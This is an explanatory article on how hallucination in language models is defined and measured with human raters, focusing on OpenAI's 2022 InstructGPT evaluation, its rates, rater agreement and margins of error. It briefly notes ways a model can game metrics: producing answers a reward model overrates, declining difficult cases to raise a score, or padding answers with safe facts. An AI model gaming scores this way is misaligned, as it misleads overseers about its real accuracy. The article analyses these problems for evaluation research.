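# Measuring and reducing hallucination in deployed language models with human feedback

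## What counts as a hallucination and how people are asked to judge it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A model may generate a citation to a court case that never took place, or a summary containing a figure that appears nowhere in the original document. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for generated content that is presented as fact but is either unsupported by the supplied text or false about the world.

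OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how a widely used chatbot answered questions about Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation and for his birthday, the chatbot gave three different titles and three dates, all of them wrong.

Developers use human feedback to train models against hallucination, and often to test the result. Raters, who may be paid contractors or users who vote, read a model's answers, often to prompts that real users sent, and grade them or choose between them. In an early and much-cited result from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT, a model trained this way, made up information in 21% of tasks, against 41% for the older GPT-3. The meaning of such figures depends on what the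 raters counted as made up and how they looked for it.

### Errors, lies and outdated facts

A model can fail without hallucinating. For example, a summary that leaves out an article's main point is bad, but it contains nothing invented. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that operates a web browser. The model is told to press "Submit" on a payment form that has only two buttons, one to confirm the payment and one to cancel. If it tries to click a Submit button, it has hallucinated part of the page. It would be a planning error if the model described the page correctly and then pressed the wrong button.

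A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Judging whether a language model has lied would require knowing what it "believes", and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had no way to find out. They therefore measured whether the model's statements were true, rather than whether the model was honest. Any evaluation that relies on people reading answers has the same limit, because readers cannot tell from a false sentence whether the model "believed" it.

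Outdated facts are harder to classify. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. After the 2024 Paris Games, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model names Tokyo in 2021. They do not call this false answer a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. They do apply the word to a chatty description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The remedies differ too. Newer data or a web search would fix the Olympics answer, whereas the model should abstain on the bookstore question, either by declining to answer or by saying it does not know. A rater with a search engine would mark both answers wrong, but could not tell the two kinds of error apart without access to the training data. In practice, most human evaluations count an outdated fact as an error like any other.

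### Faithfulness to a source and truth about the world

In a closed-domain task, the answer should use only information in the prompt. The standard case is summarizing a supplied article. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news report that a company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A summary stating that TechCorp exceeded expectations contradicts the report, and a rater needs only the report to see this.

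An open-domain task draws on knowledge of the world. For example, if a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers "Haruki Murakami", it is wrong, because Jon Fosse won. The rater needs to know that already or look it up.

The standard for closed-domain tasks is faithfulness to the source, and for open-domain tasks it is truth about the world. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. If a model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the reply is true, but a researcher who studies summarization might still call it a hallucination because it departs from the text.

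The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) popularized a further distinction, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor refutes. Extrinsic additions may be correct, but a strict closed-domain test would still count them as hallucinations. For example, it would count the correct name of TechCorp's finance director if the summary had included it, because the article never mentions it. A closed-domain hallucination rate can therefore include true statements, so it isn't the share of answers containing falsehoods. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" differently, for output that is inconsistent with a model's training data.

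### Why the definition matters to the count

The word "hallucination" was first used in machine translation research, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for content the source text did not support, and as chatbots began answering questions without a source text, its meaning widened to include factual mistakes in general. There is still no agreed definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for restricting it to confident errors, which would exclude a wrong guess introduced with "I am not sure, but". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

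Liu and colleagues instead define a hallucination as a claim that is false relative to a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the real world, together with a rule for what to do when sources conflict. They would mark a claim that nobody can check as "unknown" and leave it out of the count. This definition usefully forces evaluators to name their reference. It is also narrower than the usual closed-domain rule, which counts an unsupported addition as a hallucination even if nothing contradicts it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review several objections to the word "hallucination" itself, including the argument that a language model is indifferent to truth and so cannot be said to misperceive anything.

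These disagreements change hallucination counts considerably. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had marked as refuted by a collection of cardiology guidelines. The audit found that 284 claims did contradict the guidelines, the checker was wrong about 235, 50 were correct according to an outside source, and 37 reflected differences between versions of the guidelines. An evaluator who trusted the checker would report 606 hallucinations, more than twice the audited figure of 284. Whether to add the 37 to that figure is the same question as in the Olympics example.

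How a study treats uncertainty can matter even more. Kim and colleagues put factual questions to two small models and rephrased each question many times. For 36% of the questions the models first got wrong, they gave a confident wrong answer to every rephrasing. When the researchers told the models they could say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%. Part of the drop comes from the labelling rule. If a model never answers a question correctly but admits uncertainty under at least one phrasing, the question is not counted as a hallucination, even if the model's answer to the original question was confident and false.

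### How a model learns from human feedback

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, none of which is labeled true or false. OpenAI explains the consequence by comparing spelling with birthdays. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns. A particular pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen it in training can only produce a plausible date.

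A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues published a three-step method for training such a model to follow instructions. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good example answers for roughly 13,000 training prompts.

For the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. They fitted it so that the gap between two numbers predicts a person's choice:

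probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that the rater should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version, because otherwise it may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Training on a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

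None of these steps includes a dedicated fact-checker. An invented detail lowers the model's reward only if raters noticed similar details and ranked those answers lower, and if the reward model learned that pattern. Raters who miss an invented detail, or who prefer the answer because of it, push the training toward invention.

### Four ways to ask a rater

The simplest method is to have raters mark, yes or no, whether an answer contains a hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues did this alongside several other yes/no questions, such as whether the answer attempted the right task and whether it gave harmful advice. The resulting hallucination rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how many made-up claims an answer contains or how much they matter.

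The same raters gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7. This score can show small differences between answers, but it combines accuracy with tone, completeness and length, so an answer that scores 5 could contain a false date or be accurate but a little dull.

In a side-by-side evaluation, the rater sees two or more answers to one prompt and says which is better. People often find this easier than assigning a number, and it produces the kind of data needed to train a reward model. However, it measures only relative preference, so an answer can be rated better even when all the answers are made up.

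Checking an answer claim by claim is slower but gives an evaluator much more information. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a split of each biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and annotators revised it. A second group compared every relevant statement with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported or not supported. An InstructGPT biography contained about 26 statements, and the work cost $4 per biography. An answer's score is the fraction of its statements that are supported, and a system's score is the average over the answers it gave. Refusals are not counted, so a system can raise its score by declining the difficult cases.

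Even this procedure produces some wrong labels. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 statements from one system that annotators had labelled unsupported and found that 3 of the labels were wrong, typically because the fact did not appear on the subject's own Wikipedia page. In another case, Wikipedia itself was wrong.

The result from any of these instruments also depends on the prompt distribution, the population of prompts the evaluation samples from. Requests for biographies of obscure people will produce more fabrications than requests for birthday poems. The rater is usually not the person who wrote the prompt and has to guess what that person wanted.

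### Counting by claim or by answer

The claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one error. If ten answers contain ten claims each and five of the hundred claims are false, the claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate is 50% if the five errors are in different answers and 10% if they are all in the same one.

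Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured both rates for systems that retrieve legal text and write answers from it. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. The table gives their figures for three language models using the same search method on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

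| Model writing the answer | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5 and Mixtral tie when hallucinations are counted by answer, but Mixtral's rate is more than twice GPT-5's when they are counted by claim. GPT-4 does better than Mixtral on one measure and much worse on the other, so a buyer's choice between those two would depend on the measure.

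Length explains much of this. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 18 claims would have a 24% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.985^18), compared with 9% for an answer with 6 claims. A developer could therefore cut the response-level rate by more than half just by shortening answers from 18 claims to 6. GPT-5's observed rate of 20.1% is a little below 24%, which would be expected if errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

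Clustering also varies between systems. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested chatbots on questions about supplied documents, a closed-domain task, and found hallucinations in 4 of 10 answers from Gemini and 6 of 15 from ChatGPT, or 40% for each. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. These samples are far too small to rank the products, but they show that systems with the same share of flagged answers can differ in how many hallucinations those answers contain. Min and colleagues make the same point with two biographies that both score zero under an all-or-nothing rule, although 66.7% of the statements in one and 10.0% in the other have support.

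The response-level rate is more relevant to someone about to act on a single answer. The claim-level rate is fairer for comparing models that write at different lengths, but it gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong middle name, and a model can lower its rate by padding an answer with facts it is unlikely to get wrong.

### Validity, reliability and agreement between raters

A measurement is valid if it captures what it is said to measure, and reliable if repeating it, or using another rater, gives the same result. A test can be reliable without being valid. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark may reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its target.

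Müller and colleagues developed a questionnaire that asks users to rate a chatbot on ten statements about accuracy, sources and similar qualities. Across 386 evaluations, ratings on the ten items were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (a measure of internal consistency on which 1 is the usual maximum). But nobody checked whether the chatbots' answers were true. The researchers say that the scale measures perceived reliability and that they have not compared it with any objective count of hallucinations, so the ratings may or may not track accuracy.

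Weak practice in both areas is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standardized tests, for language models. Of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 16.0% of all the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The usual check on raters is to have two of them judge the same answers and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who flag answers at random will also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

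kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each flag 20% of answers as hallucinated. If they flagged answers at random, both would flag the same answer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% of answers. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. In a batch of 100 answers, each rater would flag 20, and only 10 of these would be flagged by both.

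The correction for chance agreement grows as hallucinations become rarer. If two raters each flag 5% of answers, they would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance, so raters who agree on 90% do slightly worse than chance. Studies of models that rarely hallucinate can therefore report high raw agreement even when raters almost never flag the same errors.

Ouyang and colleagues reported raw agreement of 72.6% among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data. If that figure refers to choices between two answers, where guessing would give 50%, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. It would then measure how often raters agreed on which answer was better, not how often they would have agreed that an answer contained a hallucination.

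## OpenAI's 2022 test on prompts from its API

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the interface through which customers' software sends prompts to the company's models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change and described InstructGPT as better than GPT-3 at following instructions and less likely to make up facts. The evidence on made-up facts came mainly from an evaluation in which paid contractors graded answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the evaluation in detail.

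OpenAI gave customers updated versions of the models that the contractors had graded. It trained these versions on the same human feedback, but by a slightly different method.

### Where the prompts came from

The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where API customers could type prompts and read a model's responses. The researchers excluded prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground, where a notice told users that OpenAI might train on their prompts each time they switched to an InstructGPT model. The test therefore covers people trying out a model by hand, mostly in English, rather than the public using apps built on it. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

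These users had also chosen an early version of InstructGPT, so they tended to write instructions. GPT-3 was better suited to prompts that set up a text for it to continue.

The researchers removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with a long shared opening, and they kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. They then put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set. One customer may send many variants of the same template, and a model trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage on the rest. The test set contained 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer, which implies roughly 1,770 customers. Half of the prompts had 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer.

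Contractors sorted the prompts collected for the reward model by use. The examples below are ones that the researchers wrote to resemble real prompts.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
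| Chat | 8.4% | Play a chatbot that answers sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a customer service conversation |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Compare hydrogen and helium using a list of facts |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the course titles in a table |

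Separately, contractors marked whether each prompt was closed-domain. They gave this label to 11.8% of the test prompts, compared with 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts and 27.4% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. Summarization, closed question answering and extraction made up only 8.7% of the reward model's prompts, so more than half of its closed-domain prompts must have been other tasks, such as rewriting.

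### The contractors

OpenAI hired its about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The same team wrote example answers, ranked answers for the reward model and carried out the main evaluation, so InstructGPT was judged mainly by the people whose preferences it had been trained to satisfy.

The researchers screened candidates in four ways. They checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and about how to rank model answers. They also graded each candidate's written answers to a few sensitive prompts, and asked for which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech. The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement on sensitivity, 75% agreement on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

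No part of this screening specifically tested whether a candidate could find an invented detail in a summary. Comparing candidates' rankings with the researchers' would have tested this indirectly if some of the ranked answers contained inventions and the researchers had noticed them. A candidate could have passed by recognizing offensive text reliably and sharing the researchers' tastes.

The researchers trained the contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions were clear. About nine in ten respondents had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors do not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them, and that the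 researchers' own preferences influenced the data through the instructions and the chat room.

The researchers hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers to check whether InstructGPT had only learned its trainers' preferences. These held-out raters produced no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. This is useful evidence about preferences, but the researchers did not report how often the held-out raters flagged hallucinations.

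### How contractors graded the answers

A contractor saw a prompt and one answer at a time, gave each answer the overall quality score, and answered the yes/no questions about it. After rating every answer, the contractor ranked them from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties when two answers seemed similarly good.

Contractors ranked the answers side by side and also answered yes/no questions about each one. The reported hallucination rates come from one of the yes/no questions, so they don't measure preferences. A contractor could flag an answer for hallucination and still rank it first, so a model's ranking can improve while the number of flags stays the same.

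The exact wording of the flag is hard to determine. Ouyang and colleagues list hallucination among the recorded items, but their screenshot of the grading page, which shows a news summarization task, has no box for it. The items changed during the project, so the screenshot may come from a version without the box.

In the published excerpt from the instructions, the guidance on truthfulness is that answers on tasks like summarization should use only information from the input and not make up details. Under the guidance on helpfulness, if a user supplies an email and asks for a polite reply, the model should not make up that the user can't attend but is free next weekend. If the user asks for an email to Socrates, however, the model can invent whatever context it needs.

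To apply this rule, contractors had to work out what the user wanted. They couldn't see where a prompt or its answer would be used, and they marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear. The researchers told them to infer the intent as best they could and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. They also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. Skipping avoids some uninformed labels, but it can remove technical documents from the evaluation, and invented details would be hardest to notice in those documents.

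### Invented details in the published examples

A few published answers show how difficult the flag could be to apply. To show a range of tasks, Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts from 15 that contractors had written, but they did not select among the models' answers.

One prompt contained a news report on the American job market six months into the coronavirus pandemic and asked for one positive trend and one negative trend. Instead of answering, GPT-3 continued the article, adding statistics on long-term unemployment and a quotation from an economist, none of which appeared in the report. InstructGPT produced two bullet points, but the positive one suggested that recent job gains had been greater than in prior months, whereas the report described a slowdown. The example answer that a contractor wrote for a model to imitate also contained a small error. It said that weekly jobless claims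 had risen from 860,000, but the figure in the report was 866,000.

Another prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe gave no quantities for the vegetables or the meat, but InstructGPT listed 8 zucchini, a pound of ground beef and 8 ounces of mushrooms. It also added a baking time and temperature that weren't in the prompt. The quantities are hallucinations under the rule against made-up details, even though some cooks would find them helpful. A yes/no flag counts them the same as the invented economist's quotation.

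A model that continues a news article instead of summarizing it, as GPT-3 did with the jobs prompt, will almost inevitably add unsupported facts. Some of InstructGPT's advantage may therefore come from attempting the requested task at all, rather than from staying closer to the source. The contractors recorded whether each answer followed the instruction, so the researchers could have calculated the hallucination rate among answers that did, but they did not publish that figure.

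### The results

On closed-domain tasks, the contractors flagged hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. These tasks made up 12% of the test prompts, and the measurement did not cover the other 88%. If the rates held across all the closed-domain prompts, flagged answers would correspond to about 5% of all test prompts for GPT-3 and 2.5% for InstructGPT.

Each rate combines models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ouyang and colleagues say they pooled the sizes because of the size of their datasets, but they also chart the ratings by model size in an appendix. A pooled rate can differ from the rate for the model a customer chooses. For example, three models with rates of 27%, 21% and 15% would average 21% if each supplied the same number of answers.

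OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gave slightly different hallucination rates: 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT, and 7.8% for the model given only supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions with reinforcement learning and used the name InstructGPT for the one whose training also included ordinary pretraining text. The announcement may have used the rate for the other version, but it does not explain the difference.

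Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Hallucination on closed-domain tasks can account for only a small part of this preference. Even if every GPT-3 answer flagged for hallucination had lost for that reason alone, this would explain the outcome on only about 5% of prompts. The rest must reflect other qualities, such as following the instruction, or false statements on open-domain tasks, which the hallucination rate did not cover.

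The researchers acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each competing to find the best prefix. InstructGPT's preference rate was 85% against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with the winning prefix. A chart also shows hallucinations for GPT-3 with a prefix, but in the text the researchers compared InstructGPT's 21% hallucination rate only with plain GPT-3's 41%. They found similar preferences on prompts that customers had originally sent to GPT-3, but reported no hallucination rate for those prompts.

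### Different priorities in training and testing

When the contractors ranked answers for training, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers explained that these were what they really cared about, but that training a model to put them first would have required difficult decisions about when it should refuse a request.

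The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a useful answer with an invented detail could rank above a less useful but accurate one. InstructGPT had a lower hallucination rate even though its training did not put truth first. Training with the evaluation's priorities might have lowered the rate further, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

Even in the final evaluation, contractors were instructed to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. The 85% preference figure includes these trade-offs. The yes/no flag should be less affected, because raters applied it to one answer at a time. Still, instructions that emphasize truthfulness may make raters look harder for made-up information. The same answers could have received fewer flags under the training instructions, which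 is a reason not to compare the 21% directly with rates from evaluations with different instructions.

### How large the sampling error could be

Even with perfect raters, a different sample of prompts would have produced somewhat different rates. For a rate p measured on n independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Ouyang and colleagues do not state how many answers the 41% and 21% are based on, so the number has to be estimated. If 11.8% of the 3,196 test prompts were closed-domain, there were about 377. With one answer per prompt from each type of model, the margin of error would be about 5 points for GPT-3, 4 points for InstructGPT, and 6 points for the 20-point difference between them. On those assumptions, training cut the hallucination rate by between 35% and 60%, which fits the researchers' description of "about half".

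The number of answers could have been larger, because three sizes of each type of model could have produced three answers per prompt, or 1,131 in all. These answers would not be independent, since a prompt that leads one model to invent something is likely to do the same to the other sizes of that model. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.5, the 1,131 answers would be about as informative as 566 independent ones. The margins would then be about 4 points for GPT-3 and 3 points for InstructGPT.

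The number of closed-domain prompts may also have been smaller. The researchers gave margins of 3 points for the 85% preference and 4 points for the 71% preference. By the margin-of-error formula, each implies about 500 comparisons, far fewer than 3,196. If the contractors graded only 500 prompts, about 59 would have been closed-domain. The researchers also pooled model sizes, which suggests that data were scarce.

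| Assumption | Answers per model type | Margin on 41% | Margin on 21% | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set, three answers per prompt, all independent | 1,131 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Whole test set, one answer per prompt | 377 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 500 test prompts, one answer per prompt | 59 | 12.6 points | 10.4 points | 16.3 points |

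The difference is larger than its margin in every row, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain all of it. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the bottom row, the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. These calculations assume the two types of model answered separate sets of prompts. If both answered the same ones, as the ranking procedure suggests, some of the sampling error would probably cancel out and the margin would shrink.

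None of these margins accounts for mistakes by raters. If contractors overlook invented details, a larger sample will not remove the resulting error, and correcting for it would require knowing how often this happens.

### Agreement between the raters

The held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the contractors who produced the training data. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.55 and 0.45. Ouyang and colleagues compare both figures with the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on ranking summaries, which indicates that they measure agreement about preferences. It is a little surprising that the held-out raters agreed more, since they were not screened. The groups may have judged different material, but the result provides no evidence that screening made preferences more consistent.

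The researchers also tested whether preferences carried over from one set of contractors to another. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings they had trained on, so the contractors seem to have had broadly similar tastes.

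The researchers published no agreement figure for the hallucination flag. Agreement about preferences is a poor substitute, because two people can prefer the same summary for its clarity but disagree about whether its third sentence goes beyond the source. They can also notice the same invented date but rank the answers differently because only one of them considers it trivial.

To limit costs, only one contractor labelled most comparisons. If the flags came from the same sessions, most of them also rest on one person's reading, with no second reader to catch mistakes. This affects the comparison between models somewhat less, because the same contractor graded all the answers to a given prompt. Suppose half the contractors were strict, flagging 52% of GPT-3's answers and 30% of InstructGPT's, and the other half were lenient, flagging 30% and 12%. The averages would be 41% and 21%, as reported,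 and both groups would find InstructGPT better by about 20 points. But an entirely strict team would have reported 30% for InstructGPT, and an entirely lenient team 12%. Without agreement data, the gap between the models is more trustworthy than either rate.

That protection fails if contractors made different kinds of mistakes with the two models. For example, GPT-3's invented continuation of the jobs article is easy to spot because it has little to do with the request. InstructGPT's error is in a tidy bullet point, and a rater must go back to the report to find it. If contractors missed more errors like InstructGPT's, the true difference would be smaller than 20 points.

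### Open-domain tasks

The reported hallucination rate covered only closed-domain tasks. In the reward-model data, open questions made up 12.4% of the prompts, while closed question answering made up only 2.6%. The rate would not have included an error such as naming the wrong person when a customer asked who built the Statue of Liberty, or inventing a book title in a list of reading suggestions.

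One published example shows what this could leave out. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It then offered other theories and noted that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate a weakness, and they suspected that the training data contained few questions with false premises. InstructGPT invented these experts, and the prompt supplied no text to check them against. By contrast, OpenAI in 2025 defined hallucination as a confident answer that is not true, so the test is whether the answer matches the facts about the world.

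Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many about popular misconceptions, to test whether the models' claims about the world were true. Human raters found that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative slightly more often than GPT-3, a statistically significant improvement. The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception, doing slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, and a pooled hallucination rate can hide this kind of variation.

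The results looked much better under automatic scoring on TruthfulQA. For the largest models, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% with GPT-3 to 69% with InstructGPT. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often".

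TruthfulQA cannot measure what the API test leaves out, because its questions were designed to probe particular weaknesses and customers ask about other things. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their closed-domain measure and TruthfulQA together captured only a small part of what truthfulness means, and they warned that InstructGPT still made up facts.

### Why real prompts were worth using

The researchers argued against relying on academic datasets, which would have been easier to score and share, because customers wanted other things from a model. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the API prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Academic datasets lean toward classification and question answering because a computer can easily check the answers. The researchers also thought it hard to collect academic tasks as varied as real users' requests.

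To test whether academic tasks prepare a model for customers' prompts, OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of such tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customer prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both academic models did slightly worse than a model trained only on example answers to prompts from contractors and customers. A developer relying only on academic tests could easily have chosen the wrong training data for these customers.

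The comparison favored InstructGPT because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. That is a reasonable test for a company deciding what to offer its API customers, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle requests from other users, or from the same customers a year later. If test prompts should reflect actual use, the hallucination result is also limited, because it came from the minority of prompts that supplied their own source text rather than the open-ended requests that made up most use.

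Using real prompts also makes the test hard for outsiders to repeat. In the checklist accompanying the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. Another team could follow the same procedure with its own customers and contractors, but it could not have new raters grade the original answers to check the 41% and 21% hallucination rates.

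## Whether preference training itself reduced invention

InstructGPT's training combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, so the difference between its 21% hallucination rate and GPT-3's 41% reflects both. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement also gave scores for a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which hallucinated the least of the three.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
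|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations on API prompts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone had a hallucination rate 81% below GPT-3's, while InstructGPT, trained with the full method, had a rate 58% below. On TruthfulQA the order is reversed, and InstructGPT scores well above the supervised model. However, its score is nearly double GPT-3's, which resembles the "about twice as often" claim that Ouyang and colleagues later weakened.

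### Checking the 2022 figures

The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper gives 21%, a gap too large to come from rounding. The two figures for GPT-3 agree, so OpenAI probably counted different InstructGPT answers for each.

The toxicity scores in the announcement suggest that it used the version of InstructGPT trained with pretraining text. All three scores match, to three decimal places, those that Ouyang and colleagues list for the 175-billion-parameter models when told to be respectful. The InstructGPT score, 0.196, belongs to the version trained with pretraining text, while the version trained without it scored 0.205. According to the announcement's caption, the results are combined across model sizes, but the match suggests that the toxicity scores cover only the largest size, and the hallucination rates might too.

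A reader commenting on Yoav Goldberg's 2023 essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* pointed out that the paper's chart of hallucination rates shows the models in the same order. Another reader replied that the supervised model's advantage appeared only at 175 billion parameters, and was small even there. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement's rates if they combine three model sizes. If each size contributed the same number of answers and the supervised model had no advantage at the two smaller sizes, it would need a lead of at least 28 points at the largest size for the overall gap to be 9.4 points. If the rates cover only the largest models, the second reader could be right.

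Chance could explain the 9.4-point gap only if the sample was very small. With 377 answers per model, the margin of error on the gap would be about 4.7 points. With 59 answers per model, it would be about 11.8 points, and the two models could have the same true rate.

### Why the supervised model may have looked better

The comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT did not start from the supervised model in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained that model on the example answers for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. For InstructGPT, they started from GPT-3, trained it on the examples for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and then began reinforcement learning. A clean test would compare InstructGPT with this two-epoch model, but they did not report the two-epoch model's hallucination rate.

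The supervised model may also have hallucinated less because its answers made fewer claims. In a separate test of toxic language, its answers were the least toxic, but raters liked them least, and the researchers suggested that they might be "very short or degenerate". They did not report answer lengths alongside the hallucination rates. If every claim carried the same independent risk of being made up, InstructGPT's answers would need about 2.3 times as many claims as the supervised model's to explain the whole gap between 7.8% and 17.2%.

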